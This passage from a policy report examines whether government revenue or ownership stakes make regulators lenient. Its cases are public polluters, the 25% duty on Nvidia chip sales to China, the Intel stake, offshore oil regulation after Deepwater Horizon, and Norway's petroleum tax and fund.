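| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is fairly strong, but the differences are small in absolute terms. For example, a public plant was only about one percentage point more likely to be a high-priority violator. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference was no longer significant. They think this is because the facilities in that larger group vary so much.

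The evidence for leniency is weaker and comes mainly from fines. Regulators punished public and private air polluters about equally often, but public ones were less likely to have to pay. This makes sense because a fine on a public hospital takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect. Part of this logic would apply to an AI company under the Sanders bill. If a $1 billion fine lowered the company's value by the same amount, the public fund would lose $500 million.

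Konisky and Teodoro also argue that public bodies can more easily use politics to escape the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over the Tellico Dam, which conflicted with the Endangered Species Act. Congress then exempted the dam. A private company can lobby for an exemption too, but it can't argue that the public owns the project.

There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to AI. Public utilities often break rules because voters resist the higher charges that would pay for repairs, whereas a trillion-dollar AI company can raise money without that difficulty. More importantly, most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, while the state and federal agencies that enforced the rules received none of the facilities' revenue. The study therefore measures sympathy and political pressure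 between governments, and provides little evidence about regulators whose own government would lose money. It is closer to a test of the publicly built AI that Nathan Sanders and Schneier favour than of a 5% shareholding.

Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson later found a more complicated pattern in water pollution. According to the Institute for Policy & Social Research's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, they followed 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. Municipal sewage plants discharged excessive pollution more often than private facilities and also faced enforcement more often. Other government-owned facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, committed fewer violations than private ones and received less attention. Enforcement reduced later violations at government-owned facilities but had no measurable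 effect at private ones.

So public ownership doesn't reliably make regulators lenient. Sewage plants may have faced more enforcement because they broke the rules more often, but regulators evidently did not ignore them. The finding on deterrence suggests that public managers may respond to a reprimand that a private company would accept without changing its behavior. It is hard to guess whether the managers of a half-public AI company would respond the same way, since private investors would still own the other half.

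### Proposed safeguards

The most common proposal is an independent manager. The Hoover Institution essay recommends Canada's public pension fund as a model. The fund's directors are chosen through a process that emphasises expertise, its assets are legally separate from the government's finances, and changes to its governing law need broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. Members of the Sanders commission would serve fixed terms and be protected against dismissal without cause. But all nominees would come from lists drawn up by the leaders of the majority in each chamber, and Congress could rewrite the commission's rules with an ordinary act.

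Independence can stop a president from using the fund's votes to reward friends or censor a model, but the Treasury could still want the payout, and a regulator in another department could still worry about the share price. A manager who is independent of politicians but has a duty to earn high returns would vote like any other investor, so the bill's list of public goals is valuable even though it is vague. The commission would still have a financial interest of its own because its running costs come out of the fund. Congress could remove that interest by paying for the commission separately.

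Congress faced this question in the 1930s, when it debated whether to invest Social Security's reserves in private companies. Republican Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who supported Social Security, worried that such a large portfolio would concentrate too much power in Washington, and Congress restricted the reserves to government bonds. A modern equivalent of that restriction would be a public fund that holds shares in the whole stock market, so that AI makes up only part of its value. This would greatly reduce the financial cost to the public of restraining AI companies, but it would also give citizens a smaller share of any windfall.

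A second safeguard would be a law stating that public shares do not reduce a company's liability, exempt it from any safety rule or count in its favour when an agency decides on a penalty. The Sanders bill contains no such clause, but it does not waive any liability either, so existing law would continue to apply. An explicit clause would make it harder for a company to ask for special treatment on the grounds that the public owns half of it. A later Congress could still grant an exemption, as Congress did for the Tellico Dam, but it would have to do so openly.

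For a voluntary plan like Altman's, the most useful rule would be for the government to refuse any gift of shares from a company while an agency is investigating it or deciding whether it can release a model. Frontier developers release models so often that this rule might block gifts almost permanently, which is a good argument for setting the contribution by law.

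## The US government's share of chip sales to China and of Intel

The US government has already taken money from a company while deciding on its export licences. Since January 2026 it has charged a 25% duty on certain advanced AI chips on their way to China, where Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, can sell them only with a licence. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House members in December how the rate was set: President Trump asked for 50% of the proceeds, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump then decided on 25%.

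### What the licences are meant to control

AI chips are dual-use goods, meaning the same chip can run a shopping website or help design a weapon. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of such goods when they could add significantly to another country's military potential. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, rules on export licence applications.

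For years BIS presumed that it would refuse licenses to export chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that BIS began deciding case by case in January 2026. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States must check that the chips do not exceed the permitted specifications.

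If BIS approves a sale by mistake, it can stop future sales but can't recall chips that have arrived, and Nvidia would bear little of any military harm they caused. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), BIS approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and its rival AMD asked to sell. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. That list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and doesn't itself ban exports.

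### The order of the decisions

| Date | Decision on exports | Payment to the government |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration bars exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy earlier limits | None |
| July 2025 | Officials begin to license H20 sales | None announced |
| August 2025 | Licensing continues | Nvidia and AMD agree to pay 15% of the proceeds |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 | Trump sets the price at 25% |
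| January 2026 | BIS begins to review H200 applications case by case | The 25% duty takes effect |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says it will ship no more of these chips to China | Nvidia's payments should stop |

Accounts of the H20 decisions differ. Cameron writes that the administration reversed its ban after the companies agreed to pay, whereas Fortune (2025) reports that the administration began issuing licences in July and announced the 15% share in August. Both could be right if the companies agreed some time before the announcement. Trump linked the payment to lifting the ban. In a protest letter, the House Democrats Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025) quote him as saying he wanted a payment "because I'm giving you a release."

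The 15% plan can't have raised much money. In late August 2025, Nvidia said the government had not yet published a regulation to implement it. According to a summary by VectorShift, H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter Nvidia reported that November, and a 15% share of that would be about $7.5 million.

Trump announced permission to sell the H200 to China and the government's share of the sales at the same time. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), senators point out that he did so hours after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network that smuggled the same chips into China.

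### Charging for exports through an import duty

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act states that "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application. The administration therefore collects the money as an import duty when the chips enter the United States. Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan and must go to the United States for the laboratory test before they can be sent to China.

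Trump imposed the duty by proclamation under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). The stated threat is dependence on foreign suppliers, since the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs.

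Chips that pass through America on their way to China do not add to that dependence. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups and public bodies, among other uses, so the duty may fall on little besides exports. It also rules out the refund that importers usually get under American law when they re-export goods. Otherwise, Nvidia could have reclaimed most of the duty once the chips left for China. Trump's steel tariffs rule out refunds too, so this clause does not show what his motive was.

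The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether the duty complies with Section 232, with the ban on licence fees or with the Constitution. Defenders can argue that it may also apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making its chips in America. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on licence fees.

A court may never rule on the duty, because the companies best placed to challenge it, those that pay it, have little reason to do so. If they won, the government could block their sales by refusing their licences. The payment therefore weakens the courts as a way to hold the government to account. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in January 2026, but they asked only for access to its records. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress may in practice decide whether the arrangement survives.

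### How much the government has collected

Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official and a critic of Trump, gives the best available figure in *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (2026). He found $955 million of duties on this class of chips in customs statistics that run to early November 2026. Customs officials assessed this amount, but the Treasury may keep a different amount. At a 25% rate, the duties imply imports worth about $3.8 billion.

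Nvidia's contribution to this total is an inference. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in its third quarter, and a 25% share of that is $600 million. Miles Taylor estimates $600 million to $820 million. The remainder could come from AMD's chips, or from chips Nvidia had imported but not yet sold. Miles Taylor found no official account of the total or of how the government used it. House investigators questioned Huang for nearly twelve hours without asking how much Nvidia had paid.

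Almost all the money came late in the year. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that no H200s had gone to China (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026). In July, a Commerce official said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). China was also letting the chips in slowly. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and adds that most of the chips each company could buy had to stay outside the mainland.

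Approvals were therefore a poor guide to revenue. The licences that the House committee published date from December 2025 to May 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped." The licences cover nearly 580,000 H200s. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, those chips alone would have brought the government about $3.6 billion if shipped, almost four times the duty that customs officials had assessed by November.

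### Whether the money bought the permission

Trump's remark and Huang's testimony are good evidence that the payment was a condition of the permission. It is harder to tell whether the government would have refused permission without the payment.

Officials had given other reasons for allowing the sales before anyone announced a payment. In July 2025 Lutnick argued that selling China weaker American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Supporters added that Chinese companies such as Huawei could supply substitutes, so a ban would cost Nvidia business without depriving China of much. Trade talks may also have influenced the decision, since Caixin describes the April 2025 restriction as leverage in the US-China tariff dispute.

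These reasons fit the H20 better than the H200. Lutnick had defended selling China America's fourth-best chip, but the Congressional Research Service ranked the H200 as Nvidia's second-best. The reasons also conflict. If Chinese chips are close substitutes, a ban does little for security, but buyers can also easily switch away from American chips. James reports that Chinese-made chips were already taking over the market by August. A defender could reply that every American sale still takes revenue that Huawei would have spent on catching up. Neither reason explains the 25% charge, which makes American chips either more expensive for Chinese buyers or less profitable for Nvidia.

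Some of the government's conduct is hard to explain by a wish for money alone. BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips that the companies asked to sell. Huang said Nvidia would pay the same 25% on its more advanced Blackwell chips, which would presumably bring in far more, but the administration has not allowed their sale to China. And $955 million is less than 0.02% of a year's federal revenue.

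But officials made the decision before they knew how little would come in. Huang puts the Chinese market at about $100 billion a year, and a quarter of that would be $25 billion. The prospect of that much money could have influenced Trump in December 2025, even though the money never arrived.

Miles Taylor reports that Nvidia added $20 million to its donation for Trump's White House ballroom about five weeks before the H200 approval. Senator Richard Blumenthal called this a sign of "pay-to-play". Nvidia says the gift was purely charitable, and Huang testified that it had nothing to do with the licences. If the donation did influence Trump, abolishing the duty would not prevent that kind of influence.

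The money probably made it easier to approve sales that Trump already had several reasons to allow. Customs duties ordinarily go to the Treasury, so they don't add to the budget of BIS's licensing staff, unlike at the agency that once both collected royalties from offshore oil companies and regulated their safety. The president has the conflict of interest, because he sets the licensing policy, negotiates the price and can present the proceeds as a victory for the country.

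### The stake in Intel

In August 2025, less than two weeks after the 15% plan became public, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, the largest American company that both designs and manufactures processors. The government bought 433 million new shares at $20.47 each, using $8.9 billion it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, mostly as subsidies for building factories in America.

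The government's Intel shares carry votes, but it promised to cast them with Intel's board on nearly everything. This is a weaker check on Intel's managers than shares without votes would be, because a tenth of the votes now back the managers by default, making it harder for other shareholders to overrule them. The government has no seat on the board and no special right to information. It does hold a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but can use it only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories.

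As part of the deal, the government cancelled its rights to reclaim $2.2 billion in earlier grants and to share in profits from the projects the grants had funded. Those rights had tied the public money to what Intel did with it. But the government's shares gain value whenever investors expect Intel to earn more, for whatever reason.

The clearest change in how an official treated Intel came before the government owned any shares. Early that August, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. After they met, Trump praised him, and within two weeks the government and Intel had a deal. Trump later said Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and had ended up giving the country $10 billion. Selling shares to the government did nothing to reduce any security risk those ties posed.

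There is little evidence that the government has favoured Intel since then. When Trump opened H200 sales to China, he said "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and others, so Intel got no special terms. The January proclamation raises the prospect of much broader chip tariffs later, with relief for companies that invest in American production. That would help Intel compete with rivals that rely on factories in Taiwan, and would raise the value of the government's shares. But other manufacturers could earn the same relief by building in America, and the investigation behind the tariffs began in April 2025, four months before the government bought its stake.

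In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, while its access to the Chinese market depended on the US government. Huang said the administration had played no part in the deal. Nvidia had commercial reasons to invest, including joint products with Intel, but any company that needs a licence now knows it can please the government by doing business with Intel.

A $2.20 rise in Intel's share price is worth as much to the government as the whole $955 million in chip duties. A tariff or a big customer could raise the price that much in a day, without any payment that a court or a committee could examine.

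Trump has also considered a stake in Nvidia. "Maybe I should do it," he told the New York Post in December, according to Cameron. Like the proposed stakes in AI developers, a stake in Nvidia would let the government gain from its own leniency, even if a court struck down the duty.

### Charging the same fee for a refusal

A charge on approved sales could improve decisions if it made the seller pay for the expected harm, so it would have to be higher for a more powerful chip or a riskier buyer. The present duty is 25% regardless of the buyer, and it was set by bargaining rather than by estimating harm.

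Suppose a $1 billion order would bring the American economy $400 million in benefits, including Nvidia's profit before the duty, and cause an expected $500 million in harm to security. The government should refuse the order. But the duty would bring the Treasury $250 million, and an official who adds this to the $400 million, which already includes it, would count $650 million in benefits and approve the order.

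Whether that is a mistake depends on who pays the duty. If Chinese buyers pay it through higher prices, the $250 million is a gain to the United States, and approval leaves the country $150 million better off. If Nvidia pays it, the money only moves from an American company to the American government, and the country loses $100 million. Huang told the committees that Nvidia would like the rate to be lower, which suggests that Nvidia pays at least part of it.

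Charging Nvidia the same fee whether or not its application was approved would remove this distortion. If every application cost $1 million, the Treasury would get $1 million either way, and the official would go back to comparing $400 million with $500 million. The fee would have to stay close to the cost of the review. If it became an important source of income, the government would again have a reason to approve applications, because companies stop applying to an agency that always refuses.

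Such a fee would also be easier to defend under the Constitution. The Supreme Court allows charges on exporters that pay for a government service and roughly match its cost, whereas a percentage of the goods' value looks like a tax. Congress would still have to amend the Export Control Reform Act, which bans even a modest application fee. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also legislate on how far licensing decisions may take revenue or company shares into account.

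A flat fee would bring in far less than $955 million, and it would not protect the licensing decision from trade bargaining, lobbying or the government's shares in Intel. A House bill, H.R. 6875, would generally require Congress to pass a law approving each licence for certain chips. That would take the decision away from the president who negotiated the price, but give it to Congress, which decides how to spend the money.

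## Offshore oil: who collects the revenue and who checks safety

The US government has profited from offshore drilling for far longer than from AI chips, and an accident in 2010 led investigators to ask whether the revenue had made it careless about safety. From 1982 to 2010, one agency in the Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the federal seabed to oil companies, collected what they owed, approved their drilling plans and inspected their rigs. On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed eleven workers, and oil and gas escaped for 87 days, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later* (2020). Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* puts the spill at 4.9 million barrels of oil, more than 40 times what operations in federal waters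 had spilled in the previous 35 years.

MMS passed on the money it collected, mostly to the Treasury. Its revenue staff worked mainly from Colorado. A separate division of about 900 people handled both leasing and safety, with regional offices in Louisiana, California and Alaska. The heads of the two divisions answered to the same director. The inspectors on the rigs did not collect royalties, so any pressure on them to protect revenue had to come from their superiors.

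### What the National Commission found

President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate, and it reported in January 2011. It traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions that had increased the risk when a safer alternative existed, and judged that seven had saved time. For example, BP decided not to run a test of the cement in the well. MMS had approved one of the nine, a plan to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed.

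The National Commission also blamed the government. The law required MMS to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil and to protect workers and the environment, with little guidance on how to balance the two. According to the commission, political demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits often combined to push the agency towards development. Its co-chair Bob Graham said in ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* that the conflict "consistently led to revenue trumping safety as a priority in the department". Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the full report as finding that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation.

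Oversight had not kept up with the industry. The commission found that over twenty years, the agency's budget for leasing and regulation shrank or stood still while deepwater production boomed. *Changing Direction*, a law journal article on the regulators' response to the spill, reports that offshore leasing grew by 200% between 1982 and 2007 while MMS's staffing fell by 36%, so each employee had nearly five times as much leasing to handle. In the Gulf, about 60 inspectors covered nearly 4,000 facilities, or about 65 each.

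MMS also failed to pass rules it had proposed. Under several administrations, it tried to make companies manage their own and their contractors' work under a documented safety system. The industry objected, and MMS adopted the requirement only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. MMS also proposed making companies report more accident data so it could spot dangerous trends, but dropped the proposal after the White House budget office agreed with companies that it would cost too much. As a result, no law required companies to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas, either of which can warn of a serious accident.

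Even the basic statistics looked unreliable. The commission found that the United States had the highest reported rate of deaths in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported rate of injuries. A death is much harder to hide than an injury, so companies had probably failed to report many injuries.

### Whether the government wanted revenue or oil

This is strong evidence that MMS was a weak regulator, but weaker evidence that collecting revenue made it weak. An industry can lobby against a rule, and a Congress that dislikes regulation can underfund inspectors, even if the government earns nothing from the industry. The budget office objected to the reporting rule because of its cost to companies, not because of any loss of royalties.

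In some cases the government gave up revenue to get more drilling. A 1995 law waived royalties on many new deepwater leases in the Gulf until late 2000, although Carrigan points out that the technology to drill safely at such depths did not yet exist. Higher bids offset some of the lost royalties, because companies will pay more up front for a royalty-free lease. MMS held record lease sales in 1997 and 1998. But if the government had mainly wanted money, it would have taken more care to collect it. The National Commission describes a drafting mistake in past leases that was costing the country tens of billions of dollars. Before the spill, most proposals to reorganise MMS aimed to fix its failures in collecting revenue, and several would have combined more of its functions rather than separating them.

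Carrigan argues that politicians and the public had come to care more about energy than about safety. In March 2010, the month before the explosion, a Gallup poll found that Americans favoured energy development over environmental protection by seven percentage points. A month into the spill, they favoured the environment by 16 points. By the following March they favoured energy again, by nine points. These voters received no oil dividend. A weak economy and the wish for cheap fuel were enough to make them want more drilling, so revenue dependence cannot be the only explanation.

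Carrigan's count of congressional hearings fits Graham's complaint better. From 1982 to 1995, MMS staff testified at 24 hearings on revenue and 22 on regulation. From 1996 to 2009, they testified at 20 on revenue and only one on regulation, which was mostly about drilling on land. Congress was what Bovens calls the forum, the body to which the agency had to explain itself, and in those 14 years it almost never asked about safety. It held 13 hearings on regulation in 2010 but three in 2012.

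Several pressures most likely pushed the agency in the same direction. Companies wanted fast permits, presidents of both parties wanted more domestic oil, and the Treasury's receipts gave nobody in government a reason to resist. Moving royalty collection out of the agency would remove only a small part of that pressure.

### The split of 2010 and the merger of 2026

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of MMS on May 19, 2010, while the well was still leaking, according to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. The split took more than a year. GAO, Congress's audit office, says the two new offshore bureaus officially began work on October 1, 2011.

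| Function | Until 2010 | From October 2011 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing and environmental review | MMS | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Safety inspection and enforcement | MMS | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Collecting revenue | MMS | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

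Salazar ordered the split three days before Obama announced the commission. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, from the environmental group NRDC, wrongly credits the split to the commission's recommendation. The commission thought the split did not go far enough. According to ENR, the commission's co-chairs objected that the divisions all still reported to the same senior official.

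The National Commission wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency within the Interior Department. Its director would need an engineering or technical background and would serve a term of five or six years, so that a president who disliked a decision could not easily replace the director. The agency would have the power to refuse drilling permits. Oil companies would fund it through fees, which would replace the roughly $10 million a year they then paid for inspections, about 3% of the regulator's budget. Congress never passed such a law, so a later Interior secretary could still abolish the safety bureau that an earlier one had created.

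GAO reviewed the reorganised bureaus in 2012 and concluded in *Oil and Gas Management* that key challenges remained. In 2016 it found that the safety bureau was still relying on investigation policies from before Deepwater Horizon. Carrigan found that the split had little effect on how leasing, inspection and revenue staff dealt with one another. He thinks it was largely symbolic and let the government look decisive until the public lost interest.

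The timing of the main safety reform supports him. The government finally required safety management systems in September 2010, when the same bureau still handled leasing and safety. The disaster had overcome the industry's resistance before the new safety bureau existed. This suggests that reorganising agencies achieves little by itself, though the version of separation that Congress declined to pass might have worked better.

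In April 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would recombine the agencies responsible for offshore leasing and safety. *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026) reports that some members of Congress seemed not to have heard of the plan. In early July senior lawmakers asked for an investigation, warning that the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the merger order two days later. People who had investigated the regulators after the 2010 spill expected trouble for safety and environmental oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

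The order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, makes a reasonable case on cost, since the two bureaus had duplicate executives and computer systems and their staff already shared offices in several cities. The order keeps every existing safety rule and leaves revenue collection in a separate office, expressly to avoid a conflict of interest. On its web page *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, the department also promises "no regulatory rollbacks".

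The order is less convincing on the causes of the disaster. It states that reviews of Deepwater Horizon blamed company failures and not the organisation of MMS. The commission did blame the companies for the immediate causes, but it also found that mixing different duties in one agency had weakened MMS and exposed it to outside pressure, and it called for "fundamental reform" of the structure.

Keeping the revenue office separate also does not resolve the more serious conflict. The people who counted royalties did not approve drilling plans. The pressure on safety came from the duty to extract oil quickly, and the merger returns that duty to the agency that inspects the rigs. The administration expects the merger to speed up drilling permits, according to Newsday (2026), and the order ties the merger to the president's policy of "energy dominance".

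The merger may change little in practice. Both bureaus already answered to the same assistant secretary, so the conflict moves down one level. The head of safety used to have the same rank as the head of leasing and could take a dispute over holding up a project to the assistant secretary. Now the director of the merged agency can settle the dispute before it gets that far, and outsiders may never hear of it. Much depends on the "clear internal lines of authority" for enforcement, which the director has until April 2027 to establish. A report on the inspection programme is due that July.

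### How Norway shares gains and losses

Norway takes a much larger share of oil companies' profits than the United States does, and it also bears much of their losses. It charges the ordinary corporate tax of 22% and a special petroleum tax that brings the total to 78%. From 2005, a company with no profits yet could claim back 78% of its exploration costs in cash the following year. Since 2022, the state has paid out 71.8% of a company's losses under the special tax each year, whether or not they come from exploration, and the company recovers the rest of the 78% through later deductions. The state also invests directly in many fields and owns 67% of Equinor, the largest operator.

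The economists Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave worked out the effect of such a tax in *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (1944). Suppose a company can choose between a safe project certain to earn $100 million and a risky one with an even chance of earning $400 million or losing $150 million.

| | Safe project (millions) | Risky project succeeds (millions) | Risky project fails (millions) | Risky project on average (millions) |
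|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 | $400 | −$150 | $125 |
| 78% tax, losses refunded at 78% | $22 | $88 | −$33 | $27.5 |
| 78% tax, no refund | $22 | $88 | −$150 | −$31 |

With the refund, every figure falls to 22% of its pre-tax value. The risky project is still worth 25% more than the safe one on average, so a company that cares only about averages will make the same choice as it would without the tax. The same happened in the earlier release-or-delay example when the public took half of both the gains and the damages. Without the refund, the company bears all of a loss but keeps only 22% of a gain, so it will choose the safe project.

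Most owners also care about how much they could lose. Without the tax, a company that could not survive losing more than $50 million would have to turn down the risky project. With the refund it would lose only $33 million, so it could go ahead. Domar and Musgrave concluded that a tax with full loss sharing can therefore increase the total risk investors take, even though each of them bears less of it. The company in the example could take on about four and a half such projects to get back to its original exposure of $150 million.

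The tax also leaves a company's spending on safety unchanged, because the state bears 78% of both the price of a better valve and any deductible damages the valve prevents. An American royalty slightly weakens the incentive to spend on safety, because the government takes a share of a well's revenue but pays none of its costs. At 18.75%, the rate on new deepwater leases shortly before the disaster, a company paid the full cost of a safety test but kept only about 81% of the revenue from the oil that the test protected.

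In America, too, the public shares companies' losses through ordinary corporate taxes. When BP set aside $32.2 billion for the spill in 2010, it expected to save nearly $10 billion in tax. The public therefore paid close to a third of the bill and also bore the uncompensated damage.

### Evidence on taxes and corporate risk-taking

Data from American companies support the prediction that a tax discourages risk when the government shares gains but not losses. In *Sharing Risk with the Government*, Ljungqvist, Zhang and Zuo (2017) studied 113 changes in state corporate tax rates made at different times, comparing firms that faced a change with similar firms that did not. After a tax increase, the average firm took less risk, mainly by altering its operating cycle (the time between paying for supplies and collecting money from customers) and choosing safer research projects. After a tax cut,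 the average firm did not take more risk, which the economists attribute to lenders preventing it. Firms reacted less to tax changes where the rules let them deduct more of their losses from profits in other years.

Personal taxes on managers seem to have the opposite effect. *How Taxes on Managers Affect Corporate Risk-Taking* (2017) summarises a study that found senior managers took more corporate risk when their personal tax rates were higher. Its explanation is close to Domar and Musgrave's. A manager whose wealth is tied up in one company can lose a lot in a bad year, and a personal tax passes part of that risk to the government.

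A windfall clause, like the corporate taxes in the first study, refunds nothing after a loss. But the study measured responses to taxes firms already paid on ordinary profits, so it can't show that managers would respond to a charge they may never expect to owe.

Financial risk is also different from danger to other people. A firm that collects payment from customers sooner makes its income steadier without making anything safer. A firm that drops an uncertain research project might be abandoning a dangerous product or a new safety technique, and the study's measures do not distinguish between the two.

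### Norway's safety regulator, oil fund and spending rule

Norway separated safety regulation from the management of its oil in 2004, without a disaster prompting the change. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate had done both jobs until a new Petroleum Safety Authority took over safety. The new authority answered to the labour ministry, while the directorate stayed under the petroleum ministry. A dispute between them could therefore reach the cabinet, whereas in the United States an official in charge of both functions could settle it. The safety authority, now called Havtil, can demand explanations, order changes and halt operations. It fits Bovens's definition of a forum and is the part of the Norwegian system most relevant to accountability.

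Workers provide another check. Norwegian law lets workers' elected safety representatives stop work they consider immediately dangerous, and unions help shape the rules. By contrast, the National Commission found in 2011 that American offshore workers still lacked the whistleblower protections that the law guaranteed in comparable industries.

The Norwegian state puts its net income from petroleum into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad and does not oversee safety. The fund was worth about $2 trillion in 2025. Under a rule from 2001, the government should spend no more than the fund's expected real return in an average year. Parliament first put that return at 4% of the fund's value and lowered it to 3% in 2017.

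The rule nevertheless weakens one reason to interfere with a regulator. Suppose the safety authority closes a field that would have earned $1 billion before tax this year. The state loses $780 million in tax, and a government that spent its oil money as it came in would have to cut spending or borrow to make up the difference. Under the Norwegian rule, the fund ends up $780 million smaller, so the government has about $23 million a year less to spend. The actual loss is smaller still, since the company can produce the oil later.

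Investing abroad helps in a smaller way. If the fund owned shares in Norwegian oil companies, a harsh safety ruling would reduce its value as well as its income. In 2019 parliament also agreed that the fund should sell its holdings in companies that only explore for and produce oil, because the country was already exposed to the oil price. But the government made these choices to keep the economy stable and to save for later generations, not to protect inspectors. It also kept its majority holding in Equinor, the company its safety authority polices most often.

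The rule does not end Norway's dependence on oil either. Withdrawals from the fund pay for roughly a quarter of the national budget, and the industry supports many jobs along the coast. A politician who would not notice a missing $23 million might still object to the closure of a large local employer. The spending rule is also only a guideline, so the government can spend more in a bad year.

### Criticism of Norway's regulator and its refunds

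In 2019, Norway's Auditor General found that the safety authority often failed to check whether companies had fixed the faults it identified, and that it had been slow to use its stronger powers in serious cases. A system that relies on dialogue and trust works well with companies that want to be safe, but it gives less protection against a company that falsely claims to have fixed a problem.

In May 2010, a month after Deepwater Horizon, Statoil (now Equinor) lost control of a well on its Gullfaks C platform off Norway. The safety authority concluded that luck had helped to prevent a major accident, and asked why the company had not learned more from a gas blowout on another of its platforms in 2004. The authority was willing to embarrass a mostly state-owned company, which is some evidence against the leniency that researchers have looked for at government-owned plants in America. But six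 years of independent supervision may not have been enough to stop the company from repeating its mistakes.

Environmental groups object to the refunds as a subsidy for oil. One of them, Bellona, complained to the body that enforces European state-aid rules in Norway, which rejected the complaint in 2019. Established companies could already deduct exploration costs from their profits, so the refund gave newcomers the same treatment. A bad project also remains unprofitable after tax, because the state takes the same share of gains and losses. A well that costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of finding oil worth $800 million loses an average of $20 million before tax and $4.4 million after tax.

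The refund can still lead to more drilling, because it lets small companies afford wells that would otherwise be too risky for them. Norwegian law sets no fixed limit on their liability for pollution damage, but these companies are also the most likely to have too little money to pay for the damage they cause. The state therefore vets companies before it lets them hold a licence, which again depends on the regulators.

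The argument that the state subsidizes oil investment became much stronger in 2020, when parliament introduced temporary tax relief to keep investment going during the pandemic. Companies could deduct 124% of certain investments from the special tax, which then stood at 56%. Together with the ordinary deduction, this meant that the state bore about 91% of a project's cost but took 78% of the income. On a $100 million investment, the company paid less than $9 million and kept 22% of the income. Ignoring interest, it could make money on a project that earned back only 40% of its cost. Parliament, under pressure to save jobs, had turned loss sharing into a reward for investing, and the fund and the spending rule did nothing to prevent it.

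### Comparing the two countries

Drilling seems to have been safer in Europe. The National Commission calculated in its full report that between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Weaver, a legal scholar who later compared the two approaches, notes that differences in regulation seemed the most likely explanation.

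But the figure covers European waters as a whole, so it is weak evidence about the effects of Norway's tax or its fund. In Britain, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended taking offshore safety away from the energy department, and the government gave it to the national workplace safety regulator. Britain spent its oil revenue as it arrived, so a country evidently doesn't need a fund like Norway's to reform its safety regime.

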